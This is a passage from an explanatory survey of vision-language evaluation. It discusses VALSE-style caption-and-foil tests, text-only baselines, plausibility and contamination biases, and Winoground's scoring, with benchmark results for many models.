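*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by several of the same researchers, tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on nine tasks. In its caption-and-foil questions, a model sees both sentences and chooses one. The solved examples come from a separate pool of items, so they cannot include the other half of a test item.

InternVL3-8B had the highest average without examples, 82.6%, followed by a version of InternVL2.5 with 81.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 81.3%. These are not VALSE averages, because they include tasks on attributes, common sense and the order of events that use no VALSE items, and the other six tasks draw on VALSE to different degrees.

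| Task | Questions | Score expected from guessing (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | InternVL3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 250 from VALSE | 50 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Actions | 250 from VALSE | 50 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Coreference | 250 from VALSE | 50 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Object recognition | Half VALSE existence items, half multiple choice | 37.5–50 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Counting | Half VALSE, half multiple choice | 37.5–50 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
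| Spatial relations | 106 from VALSE, the rest from five other datasets | 37.5–50 | 75.8 | 74.2 |

The multiple-choice questions have two to four options. If they all had four, guessing would give 37.5% on a mixed task, but this guessing rate does not explain the low scores on counting and relations. When scores are rescaled so that 37.5% becomes 0 and a perfect score is 100, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 58 on counting and 61 on relations, compared with 74 on plurality, 80 on actions and 86 on coreference. However, the other datasets may be harder than VALSE. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched mPLUG-Owl3's 88% on the VALSE half of the counting task, a score of 60% on the other half would give its actual average of 74%.

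The first three rows can be compared with Parcalabescu and Frank's results, since both use VALSE items and a choice between two sentences. mPLUG-Owl3's average scores, weighted by the number of items, were 87% on plurality, 85% on actions and 87% on coreference. The newer models match it on plurality and score a few points higher on the other two. With 250 items, a score near 90% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so this is modest progress.

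Low scores again had more than one cause. Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) scored 10.4% on actions and 9.2% on coreference, so far below chance that it probably often named neither of the two options. Adding four random examples to the prompt raised these scores to 94.4% and 90.8%. OpenFlamingo-3B had similarly failed without examples in 2024, but adding them raised its scores only to chance.

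Explained examples mostly lowered scores in FewMMBench, the opposite of the earlier finding for many models. With four similar examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 83.9%, and with explanations 80.1%. (A summary table in the paper gives 84.5% for the second figure, but this is impossible given the scores on the individual tasks.) Both studies tested Idefics2-8B:

| Idefics2-8B (%) | One sentence (2024): no examples | Four similar | Four explained | Two sentences (2026): no examples | Four similar | Four explained |
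|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70.3 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| Actions | 59.8 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| Coreference | 69.1 | 59.8 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 80.8 |

Without examples, the model scored 11 to 27 points higher when given both sentences, so the format gap is not limited to Parcalabescu and Frank's prompts. Explanations raised all three scores in the one-sentence test but only the score on actions in the two-sentence test. Perhaps they help a model set a threshold for accepting a single sentence, which it doesn't need when choosing between two. A leak in the 2024 examples would produce the same pattern, and the two studies also used different models to write the explanations.

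### The best scores for each phenomenon

The table below gives the best score without examples from Parcalabescu and Frank's study and the two by Dogan and colleagues. Where a phenomenon has several instruments, its score is their average, weighted by number of items. Guessing would score 50% on every phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Choosing between two sentences (%) | Judging one sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
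| Existence | 96 (mPLUG-Owl3, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral) | 97 (LLaVA-NeXT-34B) |
| Plurality | 87 (InternVL3-8B) | 77 (InternVL-Chat-V1.5) |
| Counting | 88 (mPLUG-Owl3) | 82 (LLaVA-NeXT-34B) |
| Spatial relations | 84 (mPLUG-Owl3, BakLLaVA) | 61 (InternVL-Chat-V1.5) |
| Actions | 93 (Idefics3-8B) | 74 (InternVL-Chat-V1.5) |
| Coreference | 93 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 84 (mPLUG-Owl3) |

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Related tests from 2026 give some idea of how more capable models perform on existence, counting and position, although none of these tests uses foils.

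In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models questions about several images at once, such as whether any image contains a zebra or which one contains exactly three. They deliberately included small and partly hidden objects, and scenes that lack an expected object, such as a kitchen without a frying pan.

| Accuracy (%) | Existence | Counting | Position |
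|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 49.1 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4 | 28.0 | 52.6 |

GPT-5 may still do well on VALSE despite these low scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 28.0% on counting here and 74.0% in FewMMBench, so the questions here are much harder, and GPT-5 is well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three tasks. Much of the difficulty comes from handling several images. With eight images, GPT-5's accuracy on existence fell to 55.3%. When Min and colleagues asked about each image separately and combined the answers, every model they compared did better than when it saw all the images together.

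The scenes that lack an expected object are the closest match to VALSE's "no" items. GPT-5 answered 88.6% of these existence questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5%. On position questions with similarly misleading scenes, GPT-5 scored 70.3%, compared with 88.5% on easy ones. Relations thus remain harder than existence for a much stronger model, at least when the scene is misleading.

Counting is the weakest of the three, and other tests confirm that it remains difficult. Cui, Meng and colleagues' *VidNum* (2026) contains 1,167 four-option questions about quantities in videos. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 59.8%, while people scored 98.2%. On questions about how many objects of a named kind appear, GPT-5.5 scored 64.6%. Some errors reflect memory or missing frames, because a model must recognise the same object when it reappears, and the models saw only 48 frames of each video. InternVL3-8B,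 one of the best models in FewMMBench, scored 37.6% with the plain prompt, where guessing gives 25%.

In *SITUATE*, Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026) showed models single images and asked for a number. Qwen3-VL-32B, released in October 2025, scored 92.3% on CountBench, whose photos show up to ten objects, and 79.2% on the researchers' own computer-generated scenes with up to 15 simple shapes. On a difficult selection from TallyQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, it scored 33.1%. The researchers consider some of the TallyQA questions unfair because the official count includes objects that are almost or entirely hidden. Even so, the 59-point spread suggests that counting accuracy depends on how many objects there are, how visible they are and how exact the answer must be. A VALSE foil that changes four snowboarders to one is at the easy end of this range.

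### Whether VALSE is saturated

Noun foils and existence are close to saturated in the two-sentence format, with scores of 96% to 98%. Actions may be too. With eight solved examples, Idefics3-8B answered all 250 of FewMMBench's action questions correctly, up from 93.2% without examples. This may not mean that the model recognizes actions perfectly, because many of the foils are absurd and eight examples might be enough to show a model that the absurd sentence is always the wrong one.

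For the other phenomena, the maximum useful score is probably below 100%. VALSE's annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the valid items, and a model that loses a few points on those items may have given defensible answers. A score of 93% on coreference could therefore be near the practical limit, and a rise to 96% would be hard to interpret without new human judgments of the same items.

In the one-sentence format, only existence is close to saturation. Spatial relations have the most room for improvement. Annotators often disagreed on these items, so some errors may be excusable, but mPLUG-Owl3 accepted 75% of the foils. Testers using VALSE with current models would learn more from this format if they report captions and foils separately. These figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so stronger models may already be much closer to saturation.

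### Whether the models have seen the data

Training data could inflate a model's VALSE scores if it included the images, the true captions or the test items themselves. Overlap in images is very likely, because most of VALSE's images come from COCO, a common source of training data. BakLLaVA, for example, follows the LLaVA-1.5 design, whose training includes academic question-answering datasets, many of which use COCO images.

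Familiar images alone do not seem to make the questions easy. Min and colleagues also took their existence and counting images from COCO, with corrected labels, but even GPT-5 answered only half of the counting questions correctly.

Familiar captions are a bigger concern, because VALSE's relations and plurality captions are COCO captions with few or no edits, while the foils are new. A model that has memorised the original caption could prefer it without checking the preposition against the image. This would help the model choose between a caption and a foil, but when it judges one sentence at a time, it would only help it accept captions, not reject foils. mPLUG-Owl3's results on relations fit this pattern, with 93% of captions accepted, 25% of foils rejected and 84% correct in the two-sentence choice. However, a model that generally tends to accept sentences could produce the same pattern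 if the foils were oddly worded, so these results don't prove memorisation.

Dogan and colleagues reported in 2024 that, without examples in the prompt, models trained on captioning datasets such as COCO did better than models trained on web pages that mix text and images. Prior exposure to COCO could contribute to the difference, but the models in the two groups also differ in size and other training. However, Idefics2-8B, from the web-page group, beat two of the four captioning models.

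The coreference items allow a rough check for the effect of training exposure, since only the standard ones come from VisDial's training set. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 88% on the standard items and 77% on the clean ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, even with only 104 clean items. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on VisDial. The clean items may also be harder, since fewer of them passed the annotators' check, but BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored the same on both sets.

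The test items and their answers have been public since 2022, so they could be in the web data used to train later models. High scores do not show whether a model was trained on them. A direct test would be to create new items by applying VALSE's procedure to new photographs, then compare scores on the new and old items.

Training on similar pictures can raise a model's score on one counting test while its score on another falls, even if the model has not seen the test questions. Peinl and colleagues presume that CountBench has become easy because training sets now contain many similar images. They also compared Qwen3-VL-32B with Molmo 7B-D, a smaller model trained on PixMo-Count, a set of photographs with object counts. Molmo scored higher on PixMo's own test images (87.1% to 75.0%) but lower on the computer-generated scenes (47.4% to 79.2%). When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of the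 PixMo data, its score on the PixMo test rose from 51.8% to 62.7%, while its score on the generated scenes fell from 36.3% to 27.3%.

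## Controls that remove the image

mPLUG-Owl3 chooses the right sentence on 84% of VALSE's spatial relations items. To find out how much of such a score the wording alone could explain, testers can give the same items to a model that never receives the image. Parcalabescu and colleagues did this with GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Each model computes the perplexity of both sentences,

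PPL(T) = exp( −(1/m) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

where m is the number of words or word pieces. The sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. If that sentence is the caption much more than half of the time, the foils have plausibility bias.

Udandarao and colleagues later repeated the test with LLaMA-2 13B, a much larger language model. They also trained the text half of a captioning model without images, first on captions from the web and then on captions from COCO.

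| Pairwise accuracy (%) | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 13B | Caption-trained text model | CLIP, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Counting, balanced | 51.2 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 62.1 |
| Counting, small numbers | 48.7 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Counting, adversarial | 69.5 | 45.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
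| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 64.3 |
| Action replacement | 65.4 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 55.1 | 75.6 |
| Actant swap | 72.2 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 77.1 | 68.6 |
| Coreference, standard | 45.6 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 52.1 |
| Coreference, clean | 45.2 | 50.0 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 |
| Noun foils (*FOIL it!*) | 77.5 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 88.8 |

Text alone gives little or no help in telling captions from foils on plurality, balanced counting and small numbers, whichever text model is used. It helps a great deal on relations, the actant swap and noun foils. Training on COCO captions raised the text model's score from 75.1% to 83.1% on relations and from 81.0% to 90.9% on nouns, the two tests that use ordinary COCO captions. Some of that gain may come from the model having seen the test captions during training. On the actant swap, whose sentences a program generated from labels, the same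 training lowered the score from 86.4% to 77.1%.

The coreference items seemed to need the image in 2022, when both GPT models scored close to 50%, but LLaMA-2 scores clearly above chance on them. The later figures probably include candidates that VALSE's annotators rejected. Two of the published scores on the clean coreference items, 51.1% and 47.5%, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of the 104 valid items, but they do match out of the original 141. The comparison with CLIP is therefore approximate, but the rejected items are too few to explain a score of 85% on the actant swap.

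### What the first control missed in *FOIL it!*

A low text-only score may only mean that the text-only model was weak. Shekhar and colleagues reported 55.6% for their text-only network on *FOIL it!*. A year later, in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained their own classifiers on the same noun data. One classifier received only the words in the sentence, without their order.

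| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Annotated object counts, no text | 50.0 |
| Words without order, no image | 89.3 |
| Words in order, no image | 85.1 |
| Words without order and a standard image vector | 88.4 |
| Words without order and detected object counts | 95.1 |
| Words without order and annotated object counts | 96.5 |
| People, with the image | 92.9 |

Madhyastha and colleagues then used an explanation method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. In 96.6% of the test cases, the foil word had the largest influence on the text-only classifier. Some nouns must therefore occur much more often in foils than in captions, or the reverse. Shekhar and colleagues had used different replacement pairs for training and testing, but nearly all the individual words occur in both. Using a captioning system to select the most probable foil may also have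 repeatedly favoured the same few words. Madhyastha and colleagues found no such bias in related datasets with altered verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

Parcalabescu and colleagues cite Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2019) as evidence that earlier foil sets had unbalanced vocabularies. However, that paper, *VIFIDEL*, mainly proposes a way to score machine-written captions against the objects in an image. The evidence on *FOIL it!* is in the same three researchers' 2018 study.

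A classifier trained on foils can learn that "ball" is usually a foil word, whereas a zero-shot model has no information about which words the foils contain and can only detect that a sentence is odd. GPT-2 had no training on foils and still reached 80.7% on VALSE's sample of noun foils, so that dataset has plausibility bias as well as distributional bias. For zero-shot results, the appropriate control is a language model that was not trained on foils. For models trained on foils, or given solved examples in the prompt, testers need a text-only model with the same training or examples.

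### How to read a text-only score

If text-only models score at chance on a test, a model that does well must be using the image. This applies to 12-in-1's scores of 72.4% on plurality and 76.7% on balanced counting, unless someone finds a better text-only model. However, 12-in-1 may be using the image for something simpler than the construction under test, such as telling a crowded scene from an empty one.

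High text-only scores make success harder to interpret. Suppose a model grounds a share g of the items correctly and chooses the more plausible sentence on the rest, where plausibility is right with probability t. Its score is

s = g + (1 − g)t, and therefore g = (s − t) / (1 − t)

On plurality, mPLUG-Owl3 scores 87%. If it guesses whenever grounding fails (t = 0.5), g is 74%. If it instead uses the wording as accurately as the best text-only model in the table (t = 0.562), g is 70%. On spatial relations, it scores 84%, and g is 68% if it guesses, 30% if its fallback is as accurate as GPT-1, and 5% if its fallback is as accurate as the caption-trained text model. These figures are illustrations, because real models can combine weak evidence from both inputs. Still, g for plurality changes little with the assumed fallback, so that score is informative, but g for relations changes so much that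 the score is nearly uninterpretable.

None of this shows that mPLUG-Owl3 ignored the image, because a model can use the image even when the text alone is enough to answer. In *FOIL it!*, a model given only the words scored 89.3%, and adding annotated object counts removed two thirds of the remaining errors.

CLIP scores 64.3% on relations, 13 points below the text-only GPT-1. Parcalabescu and colleagues treat the text-only score as a baseline that a model should exceed if it truly integrates text and image, so CLIP's grounding of prepositions is evidently weak. However, the result is no evidence that CLIP relies on plausibility, because a model that followed plausibility as GPT-1 does would have scored about 77%. A model that grounded 29% of the items and guessed on the others would also score 64.3%.

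A tester could separate these explanations by splitting the relations items according to which sentence GPT-1 scores as more plausible. That is the caption on 77.2% of the items and the foil on the other 22.8%. If CLIP scored about 64% in both groups, plausibility would have no visible effect on it. If it scored 78% in the first group and 18% in the second, its choices would mostly follow the wording. Both patterns give the same overall score, so the published averages can't distinguish them.

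### SugarCrepe

Caption tests other than VALSE also contain implausible foils. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined three of them, CREPE, VL-CheckList and ARO, using two text-only models. One, Vera, estimates how well a statement agrees with common sense, and the other checks grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Many foils were easy to reject without the image, such as "Empty zebras" or "Olives and grape inside a plate".

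Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement from COCO captions. They asked ChatGPT to write sensible, fluent foils by replacing, swapping or adding a concept, and people removed the foils that were true of the image. The researchers then calculated how much higher Vera and the grammar model each scored the caption than the foil. They placed every item on a grid according to these two gaps and compared each cell with the one whose gaps were the same size but opposite in sign. If 40 items favoured the caption by certain amounts and 10 favoured the foil by the same amounts, they kept all 10 and a random 10 of the 40.

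On the final 7,512 items, Vera scored about 49% and the grammar model scored 50%. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation because "no" and "not" would show which captions were foils.

Training on swapped captions helped much less on SugarCrepe than on swaps made by older methods. Hsieh and colleagues trained one CLIP model on ordinary COCO captions and another with swapped captions added as negatives. The added negatives raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% on the older swaps and from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe's, where people scored 99.5%. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the difference to artefacts that the model had learned to recognise. They are probably right, although SugarCrepe's swaps, which ChatGPT generated, also differ from the training swaps in ways unrelated to artefacts.

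Udandarao and colleagues tried other text-only models on SugarCrepe. Two from the same family as the grammar checker averaged about 68%, and the caption-trained text model reached 82.3%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP.

Length is one of the remaining cues. In the items that add an object, the foil is longer than the caption, so its total probability tends to be lower. LLaMA-2 chose the caption in 92.0% of these items by total log-probability and in 16.3% by average log-probability per word. A text-only score far below 50% shows a bias just as one far above it does, since reversing the model's choices in the second case would give a score of 83.7%.

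### Subtracting the sentence's own probability

Filtering changes the items. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, changed the score instead. They used generative models, mainly BLIP, and started from the probability that the model would write sentence T when shown image I. From its logarithm they subtracted a share α of the log-probability of the same sentence without the image:

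score(I, T) = log P(T | I) − α log P(T)

Giving the model one to three images of random noise estimated P(T) as well as averaging over thousands of real photographs did.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Lin and colleagues assume that a given sentence goes with the same kinds of image in training and in the test, and that only the frequencies of sentences differ. The right score for the test is then

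P_test(T | I) ∝ P_train(T | I) · P_test(T) / P_train(T)

If each sentence is as frequent in the test as in training, the fraction equals one and no correction is needed (α = 0). If all candidate sentences are equally frequent in the test, the sentence probabilities the model learned in training don't help and should be removed entirely (α = 1). Values between 0 and 1 suit tests that fall between these cases.

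Here are invented log-probabilities for two pairs of sentences, the first pair from Lin and colleagues and the second from the discussion of older tests in *SugarCrepe*:

| Sentence | With image | Without image | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are posing in a kitchen (true) | −14 | −20 | −14 | −4 | 6 |
| People are cooking in a kitchen | −13 | −16 | −13 | −5 | 3 |
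| Olives and grapes on a plate (true) | −10 | −12 | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| Olives and grapes inside a plate | −14 | −18 | −14 | −5 | 4 |

In the first pair, the uncorrected model picks "cooking" because people in kitchens usually cook, even though the image raises the probability of "posing" more. Any α above 0.25 fixes the error. In the second pair, the uncorrected model chooses correctly, but the full correction makes it choose wrongly. The odd sentence is very unlikely without the image, but it names the right food, so a picture of olives and grapes raises its probability a lot.

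Lin and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The first column comes from BLIP with noise images, which makes it a text-only control based on the probabilities BLIP itself assigns to text. The second comes from the classifier BLIP normally uses to match images and text.

| Accuracy (%) | BLIP, noise images | BLIP's matching classifier | α = 0 | α = 1 | α tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order in Flickr captions (chance 20) | 99.1 | 51.3 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
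| ARO, relations (chance 50) | 87.6 | 58.7 | 89.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced concept (chance 50) | 75.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped concepts (chance 50) | 77.1 | 81.3 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| SugarCrepe, added concept (chance 50) | 70.9 | 87.6 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |

The model's 99.5% on word order is almost no evidence that it uses the image, because it scores 99.1% when noise replaces the image. On SugarCrepe, Lin and colleagues expected the correction to help, and it does when α is tuned. But full correction lowers all three scores by 5 to 10 points, so the wording still helps somewhat, even with these filtered foils.

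The correction is more useful when the wording gives no help. Each item in Winoground has two images and two captions, and the text score counts an item only if the model picks the right caption for both images. A model that always picks the likelier caption gets one of the two wrong. Full correction raised LLaVA-1.5's text score from 36.3% to 44.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had extracted information from the images that its bias toward common sentences had kept from affecting its choice of caption.

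Lin and colleagues did not test VALSE. A large drop on its actant swap at α = 1 could mean that the uncorrected score depended on absurd foils, but it could also come from poor estimates of P(T) for very unusual sentences. The corrected score is therefore better for finding hidden grounding than for proving that grounding is absent.

### Language bias in 2026 studies

Newer studies put the wording and the image in conflict, so that a model relying on the text gives a wrong answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave five open models 2,839 sentences with a missing word. One sentence describes women playing something on a beach. The text suggests volleyball, but in the image the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. Each model filled the gap first from the text alone and then with the image. The researchers counted a case as biased if the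 model kept its wrong text-only answer when given the image.

To locate the failure, Fang and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions. In its biased cases, Gemma 3 4B recognised the correct activity or object in the image 92.9% of the time and the correct relationships, such as women playing soccer, 87.5% of the time. It rejected false relationships, such as the same women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time. In cases where it had used the image to correct its first answer, it rejected them 59.8% of the time. The low rejection rates need some caution because the right answer was "yes" to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the last, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would produce the same drop.

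Fang and colleagues then considered only cases where a model had answered all these questions correctly. In all five models, final accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the text strongly favoured the model's first guess over the right word. Each difference could be due to chance, and because the models were tested on the same items, their agreement is only modest evidence of a real effect. Accuracy was at least 90% in every group, so the wording rarely led to a wrong answer when a model had perceived the scene correctly. Fang and colleagues also report that the bias is harder to observe in stronger models.

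In *V-FAT* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested 12 models, including several commercial ones, under three conditions: an image that contradicts common expectations, with a neutral question; an ordinary image with a misleading statement in the prompt; and an image that contradicts common expectations with a misleading statement that agrees with them.

| Accuracy (%) | Choice: odd image | Choice: misleading text | Choice: both | Open answer: odd image | Open answer: misleading text | Open answer: both |
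|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 48.3 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.7 |

"Visual collapse" is too strong a term for Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice results when the text strongly contradicts the image. Adding the misleading statement to the odd image changed accuracy by 6 points or less in nine of the 12 models, and Gemini-3-Flash and the largest Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly. Nearly all the printed accuracies are whole multiples of 1/302, which suggests about 302 questions per condition and a margin of error of around 5 points. Scores on open answers fell in all 12 models, by 3 to 13 points.

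The design also lacks the fourth combination, an ordinary image with a neutral question. Without it, we can't tell how many of GPT-5.1's errors on odd images come from expectations and how many from questions that would be hard with any image. Even so, the large spread between models shows that a strong preference for the usual is not inevitable in models of this kind, since Gemini-3-Flash gets over 90% of the odd images right in the multiple-choice format.

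### When plausibility is good evidence

One could object that a model is right to use plausibility, as people do with a blurred photograph. Suppose the visible details favour "underneath the table" over "on the table" by two to one, but in similar photographs cats are on tables nine times as often as underneath them. The combined odds are 4.5 to 1 for "on". A model that ignored the nine-to-one ratio would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that suppressing the expectations behind biased answers to reduce bias could make a model less capable, because those expectations also carry much of its general knowledge.

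The objection holds when true and false sentences appear about as often as experience would suggest, which is the condition Lin and colleagues give for α = 0. In a sense, it also holds for the actant swap, since a model that rejects "A prize unveils people" from the text alone is correct, although its answer is no evidence of grounding.

In other uses, plausibility is of little use even as a guide to the truth. Someone checking an inspection photograph for a misplaced part needs the model to report the unlikely arrangement. Plausibility also helps little in judging machine-written captions, because the systems that write them already tend to produce likely sentences, so their errors tend to sound normal. In a 2019 study, Madhyastha and colleagues used a language model trained on COCO captions to choose between two machine-written descriptions of the same image. Its choice matched people's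 preference in 54% of the pairs. Their own measure, which compared the words with the objects in the image and used no human-written captions, matched it in 68% to 69%.

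## Tests that change the image, the word order or only the wording

Language models can choose correctly on most of VALSE's actant swaps without seeing the image, because many of the foils are absurd. Testers can remove this advantage by keeping the sentence and changing the image, because a model can't tell from the sentence alone which of two images it describes.

### One sentence and two images

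SVO-Probes, which Hendricks and Nematzadeh introduced in 2021, covers 421 verbs and has about 48,000 image-sentence pairs. Each item has a sentence, an image that fits it, and a second image in which the subject, the verb or the object is different. In one item the sentence is about a girl sitting on grass, and the second image shows dogs sitting on grass. The ViLBERT-type models that Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested made more errors on verbs than on subjects or objects.

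*Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) found the same weakness in CLIP. The model chose the right image for 81.5% of the verb items, 86.9% of the subject items and 88.8% of the object items, where guessing gives 50%. On VALSE, which changes the sentence instead of the image, CLIP scored 75.6% on action replacement and 88.8% on noun foils. The two results may come from different versions of CLIP, but CLIP did clearly worse on verbs than on nouns in both.

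Castro and colleagues also conclude that CLIP treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, because its scores for right and wrong images cover much the same range. This overlap doesn't support the conclusion, because scores can vary a lot from sentence to sentence and still be higher for the right image each time. CLIP scored the right image higher in more than 80% of cases. SVO-Probes can't test word order anyway, because a model can solve it by matching individual words to the picture.

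Scores on SVO-Probes are now fairly high. The best model in Bugliarello and colleagues' comparison, an X-VLM trained on 16 million images, averaged 90.0%. By November 2022 only 30,578 of the pairs were still available, so later results cover fewer pairs than the original results.

### The same words in a different order

A model could still prefer one image whatever the caption, perhaps because its objects are easier to see. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) controls for this by using two images and two captions per item. Both captions contain the same words, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each fits only one of the images. Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images for 400 such items.

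With captions C₀ and C₁ and images I₀ and I₁, an item counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

It counts towards the image score if the model picks the right image for both captions:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

The group score requires all four comparisons to be right. Guessing gives 25% for the text score and 25% for the image score, since each consists of two independent comparisons. For the group score, both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can fall in 24 different orders, and four of these put the correct pairings on top, so guessing gives one in six, or 16.7%. (Bugliarello and colleagues give 12.5%, which is a mistake.)

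| Winoground (%) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| LXMERT | 19.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| ViLBERT | 23.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VinVL, best group score in 2022 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 |
| X-VLM, 4 million images | 44.0 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below chance. A model can score below chance because it gets an image score of zero if it favours the same image for both captions, and a text score of zero if it favours the same caption for both images. When both images came from the same series of photographs, most models had a group score of zero.

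### What else a Winoground item requires

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 Winoground items and tagged the ones that require something besides understanding word order. An item can have several tags.

- Common sense or special knowledge (78 items), such as the French words for hot and cold
- An unrealistic or very unusual image (56)
- Awkward or incorrect wording (50), such as "the water rests below the sail"
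- A caption that fits both images, or neither very well (46)
- A decisive detail that is small, blurred or hard to see (38), such as the colour of someone's eyes
- Captions that don't really rearrange the same meanings (30), because the shared word belongs to an idiom or a compound such as "banana split"

CLIP's image and group scores were zero on the 38 items with a detail that is hard to see. It beat chance on all three scores only on the 30 items that don't test composition. But all the models also did badly on the 171 items without a tag, so these extra demands alone cannot explain the failures.

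CLIP and LXMERT both had low group scores in a study by Diwan and colleagues, 9.5% and 2.8%, but they seem to fail for different reasons, which is hard to tell from those scores. When the models searched all 800 images for the one that fits a caption, the right image was among CLIP's first ten results 81.3% of the time and among LXMERT's only 26.5% of the time. LXMERT apparently cannot relate most of these captions to their pictures at all. CLIP usually gets close but cannot reliably tell the two images of an item apart.

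To test whether the text was the obstacle, Diwan and colleagues generated paraphrases of both captions and trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets using the models' internal vectors. For LXMERT, the classifier separated them perfectly in 81.3% of cases, compared with 10.9% when the paraphrases were assigned to the sets at random. Yet including the paraphrases in the scoring raised LXMERT's group score by only half a point. Diwan and colleagues therefore suspect that the main difficulty is connecting the sentence with the image. The evidence is weaker for CLIP. The same classifier could separate its text vectors in only 3.5% of cases, although a more flexible classifier did better than chance.

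### Scoring the pairing as a whole

Generative models have since done much better. A version of GPT-4V with specially designed prompts reached a group score of 58.8%, and Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) later measured 69.8% for GPT-4.1 in *Test-Time Matching*. They chose GPT-4.1 over the newer GPT-5 because it gave access to the probabilities of its answers. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best systems of late 2026 could probably score well above 69.8%.

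Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates what models know. They propose a matching score, which asks only whether the two correct pairings have a higher total than the two wrong ones:

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀)

Here are invented scores for one item:

| | Image 0 | Image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Caption 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Image 1 scores higher with both captions, so the item fails on the image score. Caption 0 scores higher with both images, so the item also fails on the text score. But it passes on the matching score, because the correct pairings add up to 0.62 and the wrong ones to 0.60. If each score is the sum of a term for the image, a term for the caption and a term for how well they fit together, the image and caption terms are the same in both totals and cancel out, leaving only the fit. VALSE has one image per item, so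 the caption terms can't cancel there.

GPT-4.1 has a matching score of 91.4%. SigLIP-B16, a matching model similar to CLIP, goes from a group score of 10.3% to a matching score of 67.0%. Part of the increase comes from a higher chance level, since guessing gives 50% on the matching score. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect result is 100, GPT-4.1 rises from 64 to 83, and SigLIP-B16 from below 0 to 34. SigLIP-B16 therefore has some information about word order that its individual scores obscure, but much less than one might infer from the 67%.

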